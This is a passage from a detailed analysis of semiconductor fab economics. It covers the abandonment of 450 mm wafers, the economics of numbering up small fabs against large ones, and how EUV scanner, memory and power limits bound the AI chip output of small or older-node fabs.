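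Competition for money and engineers fits the dates better. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung promised ASML €1.38 billion for research. Only Intel paid for 450 mm, while TSMC and Samsung each put all of their €276 million into EUV. A year before the San Francisco meeting, both companies were therefore funding finer features at ASML rather than larger wafers. Smaller suppliers faced a similar choice. John Ellis of SEMI warned in about 2009 that EUV, double patterning and new materials were already more than most of them could handle.

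Chiang's own explanation is that the move would have weakened TSMC against larger rivals. He calls larger wafers "a game for the big guy", because toolmakers put their newest technology only on the largest size, and small chipmakers can neither afford the change nor fill the resulting fabs. This had helped TSMC when its rivals were UMC and SMIC, but by 2013 its main rivals were Intel and Samsung, which were bigger. Chiang guessed that Intel had 8,000 research engineers to TSMC's 6,000. If 450 mm occupied 3,000 at each company, TSMC would have 3,000 left for other research to Intel's 5,000, or 60% as many instead of 75%.

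This is one man's memory nine years later, and it simplifies the ending. Chiang says that nobody talked about 450 mm after the meeting, but the consortium continued for about three more years. ASML's report supports his main point, that customers made the decision and ASML followed. Van Gerven concludes from the interview, in *TSMC pulled the plug on 450-mm wafers for fear of Intel*, that competition ended the project, not cost or EUV. These causes are hard to separate, because the engineers Chiang wanted to keep free were the ones developing TSMC's next processes.

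The evidence suggests that the move was abandoned mainly because the toolmakers' largest customers, above all TSMC, chose to devote scarce engineers and money to finer features. Because the toolmakers' own prospects were poor, few companies still supported the programme once TSMC withdrew. Technical obstacles seem to have played a small part. Larger wafers were difficult and expensive to make, but G450C (2013), the Albany consortium, reported significant progress in their quality two months after the San Francisco meeting.

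### Would fast growth change the answer?

The programme depended on many companies finishing at the same time. *CMP's Transition to 450mm Manufacturing* (Borst, 2013) quotes an Intel manager as saying that it required "flawless and synchronized execution across the industry". If a fab needs 60 types of tool and each has an independent 99% chance of being ready, the chance that all 60 are ready is only 55%. One owner with enough money could reduce this risk by paying every supplier and guaranteeing orders, but the chipmakers never did this together.

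Rapid growth would also remove the toolmakers' main objection. If chip output doubled every year, equipment sales would recover from a 40% fall in about nine months instead of nine years. But the 2008 agreement allowed four years to reach a pilot line, and by 2014 the consortium expected volume production to take ten or eleven years from the start. A company that started in late 2026 and took half as long would reach volume production in about 2032.

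Anyone reviving the idea would also have very little to build on. In 2022, Cadence knew of no research on 450 mm tools, and the only 450 mm fab had closed.

Chipmakers kept expanding by building larger fabs while wafers stayed at 300 mm. An analyst at SEMI told Semiconductor Engineering that, with 450 mm delayed, the industry needed more cleanroom space for 300 mm tools, partly because each new process had more steps.

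### The same obstacle for smaller wafers

A new small wafer size also needs a complete tool set. METI's programme for Minimal Fab cost far less than any estimate for 450 mm, but leading-edge tools would cost much more to develop than Minimal Fab's tools for coarse features. If development cost $5 billion, Hutcheson's low estimate for 450 mm, each line's share would be $500 million if ten lines were built and $5 million if a thousand were.

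An existing small size avoids most of this. Many fabs still use 200 mm wafers, and MIT's *200 mm* estimates that a set of 300 mm research tools costs six to seven times as much as a 200 mm set. Part of the gap is because the 300 mm tools are newer and more capable. But the best tools are not available at 200 mm. In ASML's 2013 catalogue, the machines for wafers of up to 200 mm printed features down to 90 nm, while the immersion and EUV scanners were for 300 mm wafers. For a small leading-edge line, buying a few standard 300 mm tools would therefore be easier than changing the wafer size.

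Large AI chips are also a poor fit for small wafers. A half-inch wafer is too small to hold a square chip of 8 cm². A four-inch wafer holds five, which cover about half its area, compared with roughly 70% on a 300 mm wafer.

A company that designs all its own tools, as Fab2 intends to, would have to do the work of tool suppliers but wouldn't need to persuade dozens of them to change wafer size at the same time.

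## Can many small units match one large plant?

Building a thousand identical lines would spread the cost of developing their tools. Repetition might also make each line cheaper and quicker to start than the one before. That is the main hope behind numbering up, which means adding capacity by copying small units. The idea comes from chemical engineering, where it solved one problem but introduced a new one.

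### Copying a reactor

In the 1990s chemists began to run reactions in microreactors, devices with channels less than a millimetre wide. *But what is it good for?*, a 2002 review, describes how chemists at the German company BASF turned an alcohol into an aldehyde. In a reactor 5 cm wide, 90% of the alcohol that reacted became the aldehyde. In a prototype 3 metres wide, heat couldn't escape fast enough and the share fell to 40%. In a microreactor it was 96%. Adding more channels of the same width should increase output without the changes in physical conditions that come with widening a vessel.

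The chemist Volker Hessel told Chemistry World, in *When it comes to scaling up organic synthesis*, that the textbook advice is to put small reactors in parallel. Dong, Wen and colleagues, however, call this a "daunting challenge" in *Scale-up of micro- and milli-reactors*, and distinguish two methods. In internal numbering up, many channels share one set of pumps and controls, which is cheap but works only if every channel gets the same flow. In *Numbered-up gas-liquid micro/milli channels reactor with modular flow distributor*, Al-Rawashdeh, Yu and colleagues needed a special distributor to keep differences in flow below 10%. External numbering up copies the pumps and controls as well, which makes the units independent but costs more. BASF's chemists also worried that channels would block. *Numbering-up of capillary microreactors for homogeneous processes* reported in 2019 that limited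 throughput was still keeping microreactors out of most of the chemical industry.

A large fab already numbers up internally. In the earlier example, a fab with 50,000 wafer starts a month has 84 identical etchers, which can share one stock of wafers, one gas supply and one team of engineers. A company with 25 separate lines of 2,000 starts a month each would number up externally.

### Size against numbers

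Dahlgren, Göçmen and colleagues (2013), in *Small Modular Infrastructure*, argue that small, mass-produced units can now compete with large plants in power generation, transport and raw materials. They say that learning in mass production generally reduces capital costs as much as building larger units does. Large plants also need fewer workers for the same output, but cheap automation can remove that advantage. Gocmen (2014) adds that owners of small units have more freedom in locating, running and financing them.

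Dahlgren (2014) argues from theory in *Rescaling Capital* that small units have shorter lead times and lifetimes, so an owner can add them as demand appears and stop without abandoning a plant meant to last for decades. Dahlgren compares a car engine with a power station. Both turn fuel into motion at similar efficiency under ideal conditions, but the engine costs about $10 per kilowatt and the power station about $1,000. This comparison overstates the engine's advantage, because the engine wears out after several thousand hours of use.

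Dahlgren also disputes the usual explanation for the six-tenths rule, that a larger vessel needs less steel for its volume. If a pressure tank is twice as wide, its walls must be twice as thick, so the amount of steel grows as fast as the volume. Dahlgren attributes much of the saving from larger plants to design, planning and control equipment, which cost about the same at any size. Building many copies of a standard unit can also spread some of those costs.

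The learning rate r is the fall in unit cost each time the total number of units built doubles. If the first small unit costs 1, and a is the exponent that relates a plant's cost to its capacity, then

one plant with N units of capacity costs N^a

N copies cost about N^(1 − b) ÷ (1 − b), where b = −log₂(1 − r)

For 1,000 units of capacity and an exponent of 0.6, the single large plant costs 63 times as much as one small unit. Building 1,000 small units costs 160 times as much as building one if the learning rate is 20%, and 1,000 times as much if there is no learning. The next table shows the total cost of the small units as a multiple of the large plant's cost for different exponents and learning rates.

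| Learning rate | Cost of 1,000 copies | Exponent 0.6 (plant costs 63) | Exponent 0.7 (plant costs 126) | Exponent 0.8 (plant costs 251) | Exponent 0.93 (plant costs 617) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 15.8 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 410 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 160 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 58 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The copies' cost includes the factor 1 ÷ (1 − b) because the owner has to pay for the expensive early units, and at an exponent (1 − b) of 0.7 the copies cost about a quarter more than the plant. Dahlgren considers the two strategies equal because a 20% learning rate gives an exponent of about 0.7, in the middle of the usual range for plants, but this comparison leaves out the factor.

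The last column uses the exponent implied by Jones's estimate for Arizona, and in that column even modest learning favours the copies. But that exponent does not apply to lines with 2,000 starts, because their tools cost 2.5 times as much per wafer as the large fab's in the worked example, or five times as much with spares. With a 20% learning rate, a company would have to build about 50 lines before their average cost fell enough to offset the 2.5-fold penalty, and almost 500 to offset the fivefold one.

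Standard tools wouldn't get cheaper at that pace, because their makers have already done most of the learning. If a supplier has sold 10,000 pumps, selling another 1,000 is only a seventh of a doubling and cuts the cost by 3%. The large fab buys the same pumps, so it benefits equally. Fast learning is therefore plausible mainly for a line of new, purpose-built tools, such as the one Fab2 plans, and those tools start with no record of reliability.

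### What other industries learned

Dahlgren collected published learning rates and sorted them by how many people one unit serves. The 41 technologies with units that each serve fewer than 100 people, such as refrigerators and solar panels, had an average rate of 20.5%. The 26 with units that each serve more than 10,000, such as power stations, averaged 10.8%. According to a statistical test, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time if both groups came from the same distribution.

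*Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies* (Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan, 2020) compared unit size with learning rate across 41 energy technologies. The learning rate was 1.5 percentage points higher for each tenfold reduction in unit size, and size accounted for 22% of the variation in learning rates. If fabs followed the same trend, reducing a fab's size from 50,000 wafer starts to 2,000 would raise the learning rate by only about two points.

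In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (2020), Wilson, Grubler and colleagues found a somewhat closer relationship, with size accounting for 33% of the variation. The result was the same when they measured learning by the number of units built, which excludes any saving from making each unit larger. In the 350 electricity projects they examined, cost overruns tended to grow with project size for nuclear, hydroelectric and thermal plants and to shrink with it for wind and solar farms, which consist of many standard units.

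The choice of technologies could bias this comparison. Small units in these samples are mostly household products and large ones mostly supply power, so an apparent effect of size may partly be an effect of product type, as Sweerts and colleagues acknowledge. Dahlgren notes that researchers seldom study products that show little learning, but expects this to affect both small and large products. It could easily affect small products more, since failed gadgets leave fewer public records than failed power stations. The measurements also conflict. Dahlgren lists a learning rate of 21% for nuclear power, while the data of Wilson and colleagues show a negative rate, meaning that costs rose with experience.

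A bigger problem for small fabs is that the unit in these studies is the product rather than the factory. Dahlgren's small technologies include memory chips, which had a learning rate of about 20% while their makers moved to ever larger fabs. Solar panels are small too, but Wilson and colleagues cite research attributing over a third of the fall in their cost between 2001 and 2012 to much larger factories. These cases support mass-producing a small fab's tools in a large factory, but not making chips in a small one.

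### Small modular reactors

Nuclear engineers have tried to apply the theory by replacing one large reactor with several factory-made ones. Robert Rosner, co-author of an early American study, estimated that this could cut the cost of bringing a plant online by 25–50%, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *A new generation*. Locatelli and Mignacca argue in *Small Modular Nuclear Reactors* that critics misapply economies of scale when they dismiss small reactors as uncompetitive.

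The first small nuclear reactor projects went badly. A group of utilities in the western United States planned to buy six reactors from the American company NuScale. The partners cancelled the project in November 2023, after its estimated cost rose from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion and the target price of electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. Russia needed about 12 years to build a floating plant with two small reactors. China's twin-reactor demonstration plant at Shidao Bay took 11 years from the start of construction to commercial operation.

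None of these projects mass-produced a single design in a factory, so they don't disprove the learning curve. But someone has to buy the expensive early units before later ones can get cheaper, and NuScale's customers withdrew before the first one was built. A small-fab company would face the same problem, though perhaps less severely because each unit costs much less.

### Copy Exactly!

A copied fab also has to match the original's yield. Chipmakers used to treat a move to a new factory as a chance to improve the process. When Intel moved its 1 µm process into two factories that already made other chips, engineers changed recipes and equipment to suit local practice, and both factories needed months to catch up with the original one. In the next generation, a reliability fault delayed a new factory by three months, and the factory took about a year to match the original's yield.

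Intel then adopted a policy called Copy Exactly!, around 1991 according to *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004). Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. Such small details could matter, since the length of a cooling hose had once had a catastrophic effect.

Buying the same model of tool wasn't enough. Parts vary slightly, wear at different rates and sit at the end of different pipes. Engineers therefore compared the new fab with the old one at four levels:

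- the gas flows, temperatures, pressures and power reaching each chamber;
- the result of each step, such as film thickness;
- test structures that depend on several steps;
- the finished chips.

If a new factory's result didn't match the development line's, engineers had to find the cause. They were not allowed to compensate by adjusting another setting, because the adjustment could upset something nobody was measuring. Two new factories using Intel's 0.5 µm process matched the development line's yield from the start. Close copying also made faults easier to find. Within a week, engineers traced one subtle defect in the metal wiring to a typing error in a recipe, because so little else differed between the sites.

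The policy's drawback was that Intel had to equip new fabs with the older tools it had used in development. Most rivals preferred to keep changing their processes. Terwiesch and Xu, whose work the Intel Foundation helped to fund, calculate that freezing a process is worthwhile when engineers understand it poorly, learning is difficult, the product has a short life and demand is growing rapidly. A new AI chip line in a boom would meet all four conditions.

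### How much yield learning travels

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimate a learning rate of about 22% for chipmaking. Much of the learning stays within one manufacturing facility and one technology, but a substantial part spreads to other facilities, even across borders. They suspect that it spreads through shared customers, suppliers and technology agreements. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reaches a compatible result from data on new processes, finding that some knowledge is specific to the site where engineers developed it and is lost in a transfer. Transfers went better when the two sites were close together and had duplicate equipment.

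TSMC's American fabs have had mixed results. Patel, Lee and Koch (2025) report in *TSMC Overseas Fabs* that the company's first, opened in Washington state in the 1990s, took four years to run normally and still earned margins 20–25% lower than Taiwan's on identical products. In October 2024, by contrast, the head of TSMC Arizona said early yields there were about four percentage points above those at comparable Taiwanese fabs. The process had already been in volume production in Taiwan for more than two years, and Arizona's early chips measured about 100 mm², while a fab in Tainan was making AI processors of almost 800 mm². Even so, a mature process can evidently move to another continent without losing yield.

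Small lines would multiply the work of matching tools. In the worked example, the large fab has 409 tools and a 2,000-start line has 67, so the 25 lines needed for the same output have 1,675, about four times as many. An advantage of a small line is that it has only one tool for most steps, so nearly every wafer takes the same route and engineers can tune the line as a single machine. But a line tuned to its own quirks is no longer an exact copy of the others, and a recipe that works on it may not work on the next.

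### A thousand parallel experiments

Engineers can find a fault only after it has appeared. If it affects a fraction p of wafers at random, the number they must process for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is about

n = 3 ÷ p

| Wafers affected | Wafers needed | Fab with 50,000 starts a month | One line with 2,000 | 25 lines sharing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days | 6 weeks | 2 days |
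| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 18 days | 15 months | 18 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 6 months | 12½ years | 6 months |

If twenty-five small lines pool their data, engineers can detect a fault shared by all of them as soon as they would in the large fab. If a fault is specific to one line, only that line's wafers provide evidence of it, and fixing it improves only 4% of the output. Engineers would therefore learn slowly from a thousand small lines if each had its own faults. Identical lines are valuable partly because their data can be combined into one large sample.

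Comparing recipes also takes a lot of wafers. Suppose a change raises the yield of a large AI chip from 45% to 47%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, engineers need about 9,700 chips made with each recipe, or about 325 wafers in all at 60 chips per wafer. That is 0.65% of the large fab's monthly starts but 16% of a small line's. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* describes this as a basic tradeoff of any new process, because experiments use capacity that could have made products for sale. Pooling again solves the problem if each line tries both recipes, so that differences between lines cancel out.

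Having many small lines is an advantage when testing changes that affect a whole factory, such as a new maintenance schedule or dirtier room air. A large fab can try few such changes at once, and a bad one could be very expensive. A company with a thousand lines could risk a few dozen on ideas that would probably fail. But if yields normally vary between lines with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, detecting a two-point gain takes 16 lines with the change and 16 without, so a thousand lines could run about 30 such comparisons at once.

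Parallel tests could reduce the number of passes needed through the line, but each pass would still take the full cycle time. If the tests let engineers remove two-thirds of the defects in each pass, instead of the third assumed earlier, two passes would be enough instead of four. The company would also have to keep most lines identical while a few tried changes, then install each successful change everywhere. Intel did this with three sites by introducing changes in all of them within a week or on an agreed schedule. Doing it with a thousand sites would require tools that accept new recipes and parts with very little manual work.

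### Who would build and run the copies?

A company would first need a factory to build small fabs in large numbers. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, find that robot factories could open in six to nine months in China at best, while equivalent projects in most Western countries take two years or more. Once the factory opened, output would have to grow. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War. A company that made ten small fabs in its first year and grew at that rate would have made a total of about 950 after five years.

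The production of small attack drones for the war in Ukraine shows that adding many small units can raise output without purpose-built factories. Denain and Rivière report that production began in artisan workshops and grew to over two million drones a year. But the workshops mostly assemble parts mass-produced by others, including chips, whereas a small fab would have to carry out the difficult steps itself.

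Staffing is a serious burden for small plants today, but full automation would remove only a small part of the cost of a leading-edge line. If a line that starts 2,000 wafers a month needs at least 50 people to cover every shift and type of tool, at $150,000 each a year, staffing adds about $310 to the cost of each wafer, compared with $5,000 for the tools without spares. Automation would remove a much larger part of the cost for lines with cheap tools, such as Minimal Fab.

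Automation could speed up construction more. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) reports that TSMC couldn't find enough skilled staff to install advanced equipment in Arizona, and that labour problems delayed full production from 2024 to 2025. TSMC already had a working process to copy, but it still needed people to install the equipment. If robots and AI systems could do that work, a company could start many sites without waiting to train a crew for each.

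### Costs that copying doesn't remove

Dahlgren argues that many small units need less spare capacity because one failure stops only a small part of the output. This is true of engines, each of which does the whole job, but a chip line is a chain of different machines that all have to work. The 2,000-start line has only one machine for each of 63 tool types. If each machine works 95% of the time, all 63 work at once only 4% of the time. Wafers can wait during short repairs, but a long repair stops the line.

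Neighbouring lines could share spare tools. With 25 lines on one site, four spares of each type would cover breakdowns more than 99% of the time, so the company would need 252 spare tools instead of 1,575. The capital cost per wafer would fall from five times the large fab's to 2.9 times. But the lines would have to swap tools within hours, which is realistic for Minimal Fab's cabinets but not for an EUV scanner.

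Each isolated line would also need its own inspection equipment and utilities. By the six-tenths rule, 25 small water plants cost 3.6 times as much as one large plant with the same total capacity. Chemical suppliers also have to deliver to each site and prove that every delivery is pure. Patel and colleagues describe an outage at TSMC Arizona's gas supplier that sent impure gas into the fab and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers. Separate gas supplies would have confined the damage to one line, but someone would have to monitor each one.

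Putting the lines side by side removes much of this disadvantage, and vehicles could carry wafers to a neighbouring line when a machine breaks down. But the site would then resemble an ordinary large fab built in phases.

### The tenth copy

The most useful evidence would be the measured cost and ramp time of the tenth copy of any small fab. With a learning rate of 20%, the tenth copy should cost 48% as much as the first. The figure rises to 70% with a learning rate of 10%, and to 84% with a rate of 5%. The seller would also have to report how long each copy took to get from delivery to an agreed yield on the same test chip, and how many engineers this required.

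The first such test could come from simple products. InchFab and Yokogawa both offer complete small fabs, though the copies would be harder to compare if customers wanted different processes. A good result for sensors wouldn't prove that anyone could copy a 1,000-step AI chip line as easily. But if the tenth copy of a simple line took as long as the first to reach the same yield, there would be little reason to expect better from a far more complicated line.

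## How much AI computing could small fabs add?

Copying a small fab, even perfectly, would add AI computing only if the fab could make chips worth putting in a data centre. Minimal Fab's 1.2 cm² wafers are far too small for a full-size AI chip, which can measure up to 8.6 cm².

Designers could join many small chips instead. The largest square chip that fits on a half-inch wafer is 8.8 mm on each side, so about 11 would match the area of one full-size chip. They would provide far less computing power, however, because Minimal Fab's features are about 500 nm wide. Intel's Pentium processors of the mid-1990s, which had features of similar size, had roughly 20,000 transistors per square millimetre. At that density, each small chip would hold 1.6 million transistors. Nvidia's Rubin, a 2026 AI processor with two full-size logic chips, has 336 billion, so matching its transistor count would take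 about 215,000 of the small chips.

Joining chips also slows them down. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel says data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more inside a chip, around one terabyte a second between chips in the same rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. Large models already run on many processors at once, and splitting each processor into smaller pieces sends more of the data over the slower links.

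### The older-node penalty

A small fab with larger wafers could use an older process that doesn't need EUV. Its chips would have fewer transistors and use more energy per operation.

| Process | Transistors per mm² | Energy per operation (3 nm = 1) | Computing from a 1 GW site (3 nm = 100%) | Cost of a site with equal computing, if chips were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 13 million | 17 | 6% | $300 billion |
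| 14 nm class | 26 million | 5 | 20% | $90 billion |
| 7 nm | 66 million | 2 | 50% | $35 billion |
| 3 nm | About 200 million | 1 | 100% | $18 billion ($50 billion with chips at today's prices) |

The densities are those of Nvidia processors. The energy column compounds the savings TSMC has advertised for each new process since 28 nm. Those savings are for logic circuits at a fixed speed, but memory and data links use much of a processor's power, so the true energy gap is probably smaller.

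The last column starts from Patel's figure of about $50 billion for a gigawatt of AI data centre. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), which his interviewer Dwarkesh Patel co-wrote, estimates that chips account for 60–70% of the spending, which leaves about $18 billion for everything else. If 7 nm chips were free, a site would have to be twice as large but would still cost less than a 3 nm site does today. A site with free 14 nm chips would cost more than the 3 nm site, because it would have to be five times as large.

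Some companies could not power the larger site at any reasonable price. Connecting a large new source of electricity to the American grid takes over five years, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, although many data centres avoid the wait by generating their own power. China has more than twice as much electricity generation as the United States and is adding to it more than ten times as fast, so inefficient chips are less of a handicap there.

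Comparing old and new processors can exaggerate how much the manufacturing process matters. Nvidia's 7 nm A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and Rubin about 5,000 trillion, but Rubin has two large chips instead of one and draws far more power. A new 7 nm design could also use newer ideas, such as calculating with shorter numbers. But Patel warns that counting operations leaves out much of the difference in performance. He says Nvidia's Blackwell generation outperforms the previous one about 20-fold on two large models running at 100 tokens a second, though both generations use nearly the same process. Much of the gain comes from faster links and memory, and he expects that designers could bring only some of it to 7 nm chips. He thinks a return to 7 nm is possible if computing becomes valuable enough, but unlikely on a large scale.

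### Older logic stacked on memory

A more promising way to use an older process is to bond the logic chip directly to its memory. In an ordinary accelerator, data enters through the edges of the logic chip. With the memory on top, thousands of short connections can cover the whole surface, which reduces the energy needed to move each bit.

How much this helps depends on how many requests share each weight that the processor fetches from memory. If b requests share it, then

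energy per calculation = logic energy + fetching energy ÷ b

The next table uses illustrative energy values. Fetching an 8-bit weight takes 32 picojoules from memory beside the chip and 8 picojoules from memory on top of it. The calculation itself takes 0.3 picojoules at 3 nm, 0.6 at 7 nm and 1.5 at 14 nm.

| Requests sharing each weight | 3 nm, memory beside it | 7 nm, memory on top | 14 nm, memory on top |
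|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.3 | 8.6 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 80 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

The older chips perform better when few requests share a weight, as in services that prioritize speed over cost. Customers do seem to value speed. Patel estimates that Anthropic could have cut the price of one of its models by a factor of four or five by running it at about half the speed, and says it didn't because nobody wants a slow model. But the newer logic performs better for training and high-volume services, which share each weight widely.

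Stacking could also be used with newer processes. Patel points out that almost any packaging method that works at 7 nm would probably work at 3 nm, and a stacked 3 nm chip would beat both older chips in every row of the table. Heat limits all such designs, because memory loses data faster when it sits against a hot processor. Stacked chips also still need memory wafers, which are scarce.

### What Chinese chipmakers do without EUV

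China has no EUV machines in production, so its industry is testing older-node AI chips at large scale. SMIC, its leading foundry, makes 7 nm-class chips with ASML's immersion scanners and multipatterning. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor found that density had improved further but a significant efficiency gap remained. Huawei has partly made up for this gap by joining two logic chips in one package. Huawei expects its next AI processor in early 2027, three quarters earlier than it originally planned, according to *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

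These chips sell as fast as SMIC can make them. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes manufacturing capacity as a more immediate constraint than design skill. Huawei has 43% of SMIC's advanced capacity and Cambricon, another designer, has 11%, according to *华为43%，寒武11%* (TMTPost, 2026). *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter.

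A small Chinese fab that could run a 7 nm process would therefore find customers immediately. This is weaker evidence of demand in other countries, because Chinese companies have trouble buying anything better. China is also short of memory, not only logic chips. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* cites a SemiAnalysis projection that China would ship fewer AI chips in 2026 than in 2025, mainly because it couldn't make enough stacked memory.

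### How many scanners a gigawatt needs

Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory. Each 3 nm wafer passes through an EUV scanner about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million exposures. The other wafers, mostly memory, bring the total to around 2 million. A scanner that exposes 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time can make

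75 × 8,760 × 0.9 = 590,000 exposures a year

so making a gigawatt of chips a year occupies about three and a half scanners. Patel's 75 wafers an hour is only a third of ASML's rating for its newest standard machine. If scanners averaged 150 in practice, a gigawatt would need fewer than two.

ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard EUV scanners. It planned to add 30% for 2027, bringing the total to about 85, and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that ASML can do this without building new cleanrooms. In March, Patel had expected ASML to make only slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, so its plans are about two years ahead of his forecast. If AI got all the scanners, those delivered in 2027 would support another 24 GW of chips a year at Patel's rate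 of scanners per gigawatt, and those delivered in 2028 would support another 31 GW.

Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML doesn't expect to meet demand for its machines in 2027 or 2028, and that some customers have asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. Buyers often over-order during a shortage, so the gap between supply and demand may be smaller than it looks. Even so, a newcomer would have to compete with TSMC, Samsung and the memory makers for every machine.

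As in the earlier examples, dividing scarce scanners among small fabs adds no chips. A company with 24 scanners could start about 59,000 wafers a month at 3 nm in one large fab, but only 40,000 in eight mini-fabs, because each mini-fab needs three scanners to start 5,000 wafers a month. Twelve mini-fabs with two scanners each could match the large fab by starting 4,900 wafers a month apiece, but only if every scanner were always busy. Under ASML's plans, the number of scanners in use would grow by about 25% a year, so the eight mini-fabs would have to start using their scanners 21 months sooner than the large fab to make up for their lower output.

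### Cleanrooms, memory and packaging

The tightest limit on AI chip production has moved several times. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's stacked memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. More logic fabs would therefore have added few AI chips that year.

The packaging constraint then eased. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the same four companies used 98–99% of TSMC's main packaging capacity around the start of 2025 but 83–86% for the rest of the year, as TSMC expanded. It forecasts capacity of 90,000–110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, up from 65,000–75,000 a year earlier.

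By March 2026, the main shortage was of 3 nm wafers. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They wrote that TSMC couldn't add more capacity because it had no cleanroom space for the tools, and that the lack of space would last about two years. A building put up quickly would therefore be valuable, especially if it held a large fab's tools. But ASML now expects a shortage of scanners in the same two years, so a company that finished its building early might have to wait for them.

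Memory was the next limit in the analysis. Stacked memory takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and the newest type takes nearly four times as much. Ordinary memory had also become so profitable that its makers had little reason to switch more wafers to stacked memory.

Accelerators can't simply use ordinary memory instead. Patel calculates that one of Rubin's stacks delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second through 11–13 mm of the chip's edge. Ordinary memory would deliver 64–128 gigabytes a second through the same length of edge, 20 to 40 times less, so most of the processor would sit idle waiting for data.

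Patel estimates that each 3 nm wafer needs about three memory wafers. A mini-fab with 5,000 wafer starts a month would therefore need other manufacturers to make about 15,000 more memory wafers a month. Its owner would also control only a small part of an accelerator's cost. Epoch AI estimates that logic made up 13–14% of spending on AI chip components in late 2025, while memory made up 63%.

Making logic on older nodes avoids the 1.1 million EUV exposures that 3 nm wafers need for each gigawatt's worth of Rubin computing, leaving about 0.9 million. If EUV scanners were the only limit, the industry could get about twice as much computing from the same number of them by making logic at 7 nm and using the freed scanners for memory. The industry would also need twice the electricity, and more memory if the older chips used it less efficiently.

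### Five routes compared

Output in the comparison is given in Rubin processors or the equivalent. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 3 nm smartphone wafers, about 109,000, to AI would yield roughly 700,000 Rubins, or about six per wafer. This is fewer than chip size alone would suggest, probably because Rubin systems also use 3 nm wafers for their central processors and network switches. A gigawatt of AI computing contains about 330,000 Rubins. All entries are for full output at a mature yield, and a question mark indicates a number that is little better than a guess.

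| Route | Lead time | Capital | Accelerators a year | Binding input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Minimal Fab lines | 2 years or more (?) | $5 billion at the target price, $50 billion at the 2020 price | None | Feature size |
| Mini-fab, 5,000 starts a month at 3 nm | 3–4 years, or longer if ASML is sold out | $4–6 billion | 360,000 | EUV scanners, then memory |
| Direct-write fab with 100 electron-beam machines, 3 nm class | Unknown | $1.4 billion (?) | 360 (?) | Writing speed |
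| Quick fab for 7 nm AI chips, 20,000 starts a month | 2.5–3 years (?) | $5–6 billion (?) | 240,000–480,000 (?) | Memory and electricity |
| Gigafab phase, 40,000 starts a month at 3 nm | About 4 years on a new site, 3 on an existing one (?) | $23 billion | 2.9 million | EUV scanners, then memory |

At the pace estimated earlier, the thousand Minimal Fab lines would process as much silicon in a year as 16,000 300 mm wafers. That silicon would hold about as many transistors as 70 Rubin GPUs, but no one could assemble them into anything like a Rubin. The lead time comes from building the 50,000 tools, since a finished line takes only days to set up.

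The capital cost of the gigafab phase is based on Creative Strategies' estimate of about $580,000 per monthly wafer start for 2 nm capacity. In the earlier tool example for 5,000 starts, the capital cost per wafer is 1.4 times the large fab's, or twice the large fab's with spare tools. The mini-fab therefore needs $11,000–16,000 of capital for each accelerator it makes in a year, compared with about $8,000 for the gigafab phase. The difference is small next to the data centre cost of about $150,000 per Rubin. An owner could easily afford the mini-fab if it produced chips a year sooner, but scanner deliveries make that unlikely.

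The direct-write entry assumes machines like Mapper's, at $10 million each, running 500 times slower to write finer features. A hundred of them, costing $1 billion, could write the 20 finest layers on about 60 wafers a year. Buying one each of the other tools would cost roughly another $400 million.

The 7 nm fab has the best case among the small designs. At a third of 3 nm's transistor density, its 240,000 wafers a year would provide as much computing as 480,000 Rubins. The lower figure allows for slower links between more chips. Either way, the chips would draw about 2.9 GW, compared with 0.7–1.4 GW for the same computing at 3 nm. The capital cost is extrapolated from Creative Strategies' figure for 5 nm, and the lead time from the 32 months TSMC took in Kumamoto, where the processes were older and simpler.

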